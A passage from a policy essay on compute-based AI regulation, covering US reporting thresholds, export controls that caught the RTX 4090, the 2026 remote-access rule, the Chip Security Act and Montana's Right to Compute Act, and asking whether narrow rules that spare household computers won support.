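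The order did not exempt consumers, and its cluster rule expressly covered individuals, but its thresholds made an exemption unnecessary. Someone would have needed about 600,000 RTX 4090s in one building to own a reportable cluster. A network of home computers would never have counted as a cluster, however fast it was, and neither would two linked data centers that each fell just short of the threshold. The rule on models did not have this gap, because it counted operations wherever the chips were.

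Other parts of the order applied to much smaller users. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 operations, which 32 H100s could perform in 90 days. The order also told Commerce to propose identity checks for foreigners who opened accounts of any size with foreign resellers of US cloud services. A student in Kenya who rented one small server from a reseller would have had to provide a name, an address and payment details, and the reseller would have recorded the time and IP address of each visit. The checks were meant to stop foreign hackers, and Commerce could exempt types of account, but they show how easily an order that regulates large-scale AI can also affect ordinary customers.

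Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, marks it as defunct. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order as an obstacle to innovation. The order also covered many other matters, including civil rights and immigration, so its repeal was not a judgment on compute thresholds alone. The reporting rules ended with the order even though they spared household computers.

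### The rules that Commerce proposed in 2024

Commerce had used its interim powers while working on permanent regulations. In January 2024, it proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a very large model. The proposal rested partly on an order Trump had signed at the end of his first term, so it still had some legal basis after the repeal of Biden's order.

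The Bureau of Industry and Security published the second proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, in September 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent them further questions. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum speed of the links in a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. This would have narrowed the rule slightly further by leaving out large clusters with slower networks.

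The United States came close to having a regular national report on large AI clusters, but neither proposal seems to have become a final rule.

### Thresholds for models in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the presumption implies, and the Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025.

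Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, people who modify someone else's model generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Anyone modifying a large model on a home computer is unlikely to reach that threshold.

California's first attempt was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud companies. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would also have made operators of very large clusters identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he criticized its focus on the largest and most expensive models, saying it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized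 models might prove just as dangerous. AI companies had lobbied hard against the bill, so this may not have been his only reason.

A year later he signed Senate Bill 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers of frontier models have to report critical safety incidents to the state. The new law does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

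The following table shows how much hardware these thresholds represent, with H100s at 40% of their top speed and RTX 4090s at 22%:

| Threshold | Where it applied or applies | H100s for 90 days | RTX 4090s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Biden's order; California | 32,000 | 350,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 3,200 | 35,000 |
| 10^23 | Biden's order, for biological models | 32 | 350 |

The European and Californian laws spare households about as completely as Biden's order did, and they have remained in force. But they use compute only to decide which developers have duties. Neither sets up a chip registry or gives inspectors a list of clusters, so a regulator relies largely on developers to report that they have crossed the threshold, and a developer training a large model in secret would not report it. Europe and California have accepted a narrow threshold, which is a smaller step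 than accepting data-center-scale monitoring.

### How a gaming card came under export controls

In export law, governments have had to decide, chip by chip, what counts as data-center hardware. Under the US controls of October 2022, a chip needed a license for export to China if it met a threshold for arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The RTX 4090 reaches only 64 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it. Shavit's definition of an ML chip excludes it for the same reason.

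NVIDIA then made versions of its A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, with links of only 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, was meant to restrict China's ability to modernize its military with advanced technology. To stop sales of chips like the H800, the bureau dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by arithmetic speed, sometimes combined with chip size.

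The measure of speed is called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more came under the main control. The figures for three NVIDIA chips, using 16-bit numbers, are:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (data center) | 312 | 4,992 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 330 | 5,280 |
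| H100 (data center) | 989 | 15,824 |

The figure of 330 for the RTX 4090 is twice the speed used in the earlier training-time estimates, because the card runs faster when it also keeps its running sums at 16 bits. By this measure, the gaming card is slightly faster than the A100, which the bureau certainly wanted to control.

The 2023 rule tried to separate consumer products from other chips. Below a TPP of 4,800, a chip was exempt if its maker had neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. Above that threshold, even a consumer chip needed a license, unless the seller notified the bureau in advance and used a special exception for consumer products. The RTX 4090 was about 10% over the threshold. NVIDIA soon released the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP just under 4,800.

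The bureau dropped the one test that clearly distinguished data-center chips after finding that companies could get around it. The remaining test also covered the best gaming card, the RTX 4090, although officials had not set out to regulate gaming. A chip registry based on the same measure would have included that card too. As gaming cards get faster, a fixed limit on speed will cover more of them unless officials raise it or write a firm exemption for consumer products.

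The bureau now presumes the opposite for some chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, certain advanced chips count as data-center chips if their designer lacks approved or authorized status, unless the factory or packaging company can overcome that presumption. In November 2026, the bureau left fewer ways to overcome it.

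### The worldwide licensing rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It also controlled the export of some models' weights. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious users while still letting trusted buyers get the chips for large clusters.

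Under an exception for small buyers, a customer in most countries could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual license. Universities and start-ups would rarely have needed more.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to a new administration that faced protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Exempting small customers had not satisfied the chip companies, which stood to lose sales, or the governments whose countries the rule placed in a lower tier. The bureau did not rescind the rule until November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the exception for small orders among the parts rescinded.

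### Rented chips in other countries

The rule that ended the diffusion rule also introduced the closest thing yet to Egan and Heim's customer checks. Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The bureau had told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

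The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring a license on 19 November 2026 for exporters to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries. A data center also needs a license if it takes on such customers later, and one that already has them must get a license within 90 days. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

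The limit is 12 million TPP. With the H100's TPP from the table above,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for a similar figure, about 750. Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly a ninth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The limit is about 1/130 of the cluster threshold in Biden's order. The rule also counts linked data centers together, so a company can't avoid it by splitting its chips between two buildings, as it could have under the order.

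Exporters have to keep records of how the data center checks its customers, to show that they did not know of a forbidden use. The records must cover who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

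Egan and Heim wanted checks on every customer above a threshold, because any of them might be training a dangerous model. The new rule depends on where the customer's owners are based. An American company could rent a hundred times as many chips in the same building without triggering it. The rule may work well against Chinese competition, but the US government would learn very little from it about American frontier developers.

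The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had asked Congress for a law extending its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that earlier position. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend those powers, sponsored by the Republican Mike Lawler, but the Senate has not (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

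Other governments have started to collect similar information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Malaysia could then check one figure against the other.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would go further toward a chip registry by requiring a way to verify where each exported AI chip is. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025 to stop these chips from being smuggled to China.

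The *Chip Security Act* became narrower as it went through Congress. The original version (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) covered every chip in certain export classes, including the class that had covered the RTX 4090. A draft submitted to the House Rules Committee in July 2025 allowed the Secretary of Commerce to limit the bill to products marketed for AI data centers. By June 2026, the exclusion was in the text itself. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), nothing in the measure directs the secretary to require tracking for exported chips "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". The same list of exclusions includes chips inside the United States, remote "kill switches" and physical changes to hardware.

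This wording protects gamers less than it may seem to. The act does not require the secretary to track gaming cards, but it does not forbid this either, and another clause preserves any other powers the secretary has under export law.

Commerce could choose among several ways to verify a chip's location, including regular audits, statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed signals like those described in the previous section. The amendment would also allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and current user of every covered chip outside the United States. That record would be a real chip registry, similar to the one CNAS proposed in 2023, which also left out chips inside the United States.

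In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a campaigner who says she has no legal experience, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. She also notes that the committee version calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner might know when to move chips in or out. This objection is sound, because the calculations behind both Shavit's scheme and CNAS's register depend on owners being unable to predict which chips inspectors will ask for.

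The chip industry opposed the bill anyway. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a later account from MIT Technology Review, in which Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said that NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. But Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the company has since announced that it will require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where its chips are.

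wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. By November, the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defense bill along with two other bills, neither of which concerns household computers. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips abroad. The Match Act would press US allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment.

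In early December, Eastland reported that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to include the three bills in the final defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but it had not yet done so, and the final text was unpublished. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, summed up the Chip Security Act by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Taken literally, that would include every exported gaming card, which is more than Huizenga's amendment would require.

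### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature went in the other direction with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which treats owning and using computing resources as part of the rights to property and free expression. Restrictions on lawful private use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is close to the strictest test American courts apply to a law. According to the bill's preamble, governments increasingly propose "far-reaching restrictions" on private computing. The bill passed the state senate on 1 March 2025 and the house on 28 March, and the governor signed it in mid-April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

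The act has no size limit. Its definition of computational resources includes hardware, software and networks, so it protects the owner of a large data center as well as someone with a gaming computer. The legislators evidently did not share Shavit's view that large facilities are a separate case. A rule's scope could still matter in court, because an interest only counts as compelling if the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means. Montana would find it hard to defend a rule for every GPU if a rule for large clusters would achieve the same goal.

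A plain sales register might not fall under the act, because the act applies to government actions that restrict the common or intended use of computing resources, and the owner of a registered GPU can still use it freely. A license for large clusters would be easier to challenge. Yudkowsky's universal but light demand could therefore conceivably survive in Montana where Muehlhauser's narrower and stricter one would not. But the act binds only state and local government and doesn't affect federal law, so it has little practical effect on any of the schemes for monitoring chips.

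### Whether the narrow scope won support

These measures show that governments can adopt narrow rules, but not that the rules passed because they were narrow. No government appears to have put a register of all GPUs to a vote, so there is no failed broad scheme to compare them with. Better evidence would come from a survey that asked some people about a universal register and others about one for data-center chips, or from a consultation in which the same groups commented on both.

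Rivalry with China, which has little to do with gaming cards, is another explanation for the American chip rules. The three bills have sponsors from both parties, who mostly talk about keeping chips out of Chinese hands. Support grew in November 2026 as Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, came under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers cited the case when they called for the bills to pass. Huang then resigned, and NVIDIA's board reinstated him 11 days later.

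These rules also mainly burden people outside the United States. The government restricted exports of the RTX 4090, a popular gaming card, but American gamers could still buy one. Huizenga's amendment does not cover chips inside the country. American politicians may find chip controls acceptable when they affect foreigners, and care less about the difference between gaming cards and data-center chips. If so, support for the Chip Security Act is weak evidence of how Americans would receive a domestic register, even one limited to data centers.

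There is better evidence about who opposes narrow rules. In 2025, NVIDIA led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the Gain AI Act removed from that year's defense bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before NVIDIA could sell them to China. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, told NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. These figures come from NVIDIA's opponent in the dispute, but they fit the worry that a rule affecting only a few companies will have few but very determined enemies.

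Those companies can sometimes weaken a rule without defeating it. The first version of the Chip Security Act gave Commerce 180 days to require location checks, while later versions allow a year. Rehman attributes the change to industry pressure but says this is an assumption. The act could bring NVIDIA new compliance costs and reporting duties (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).
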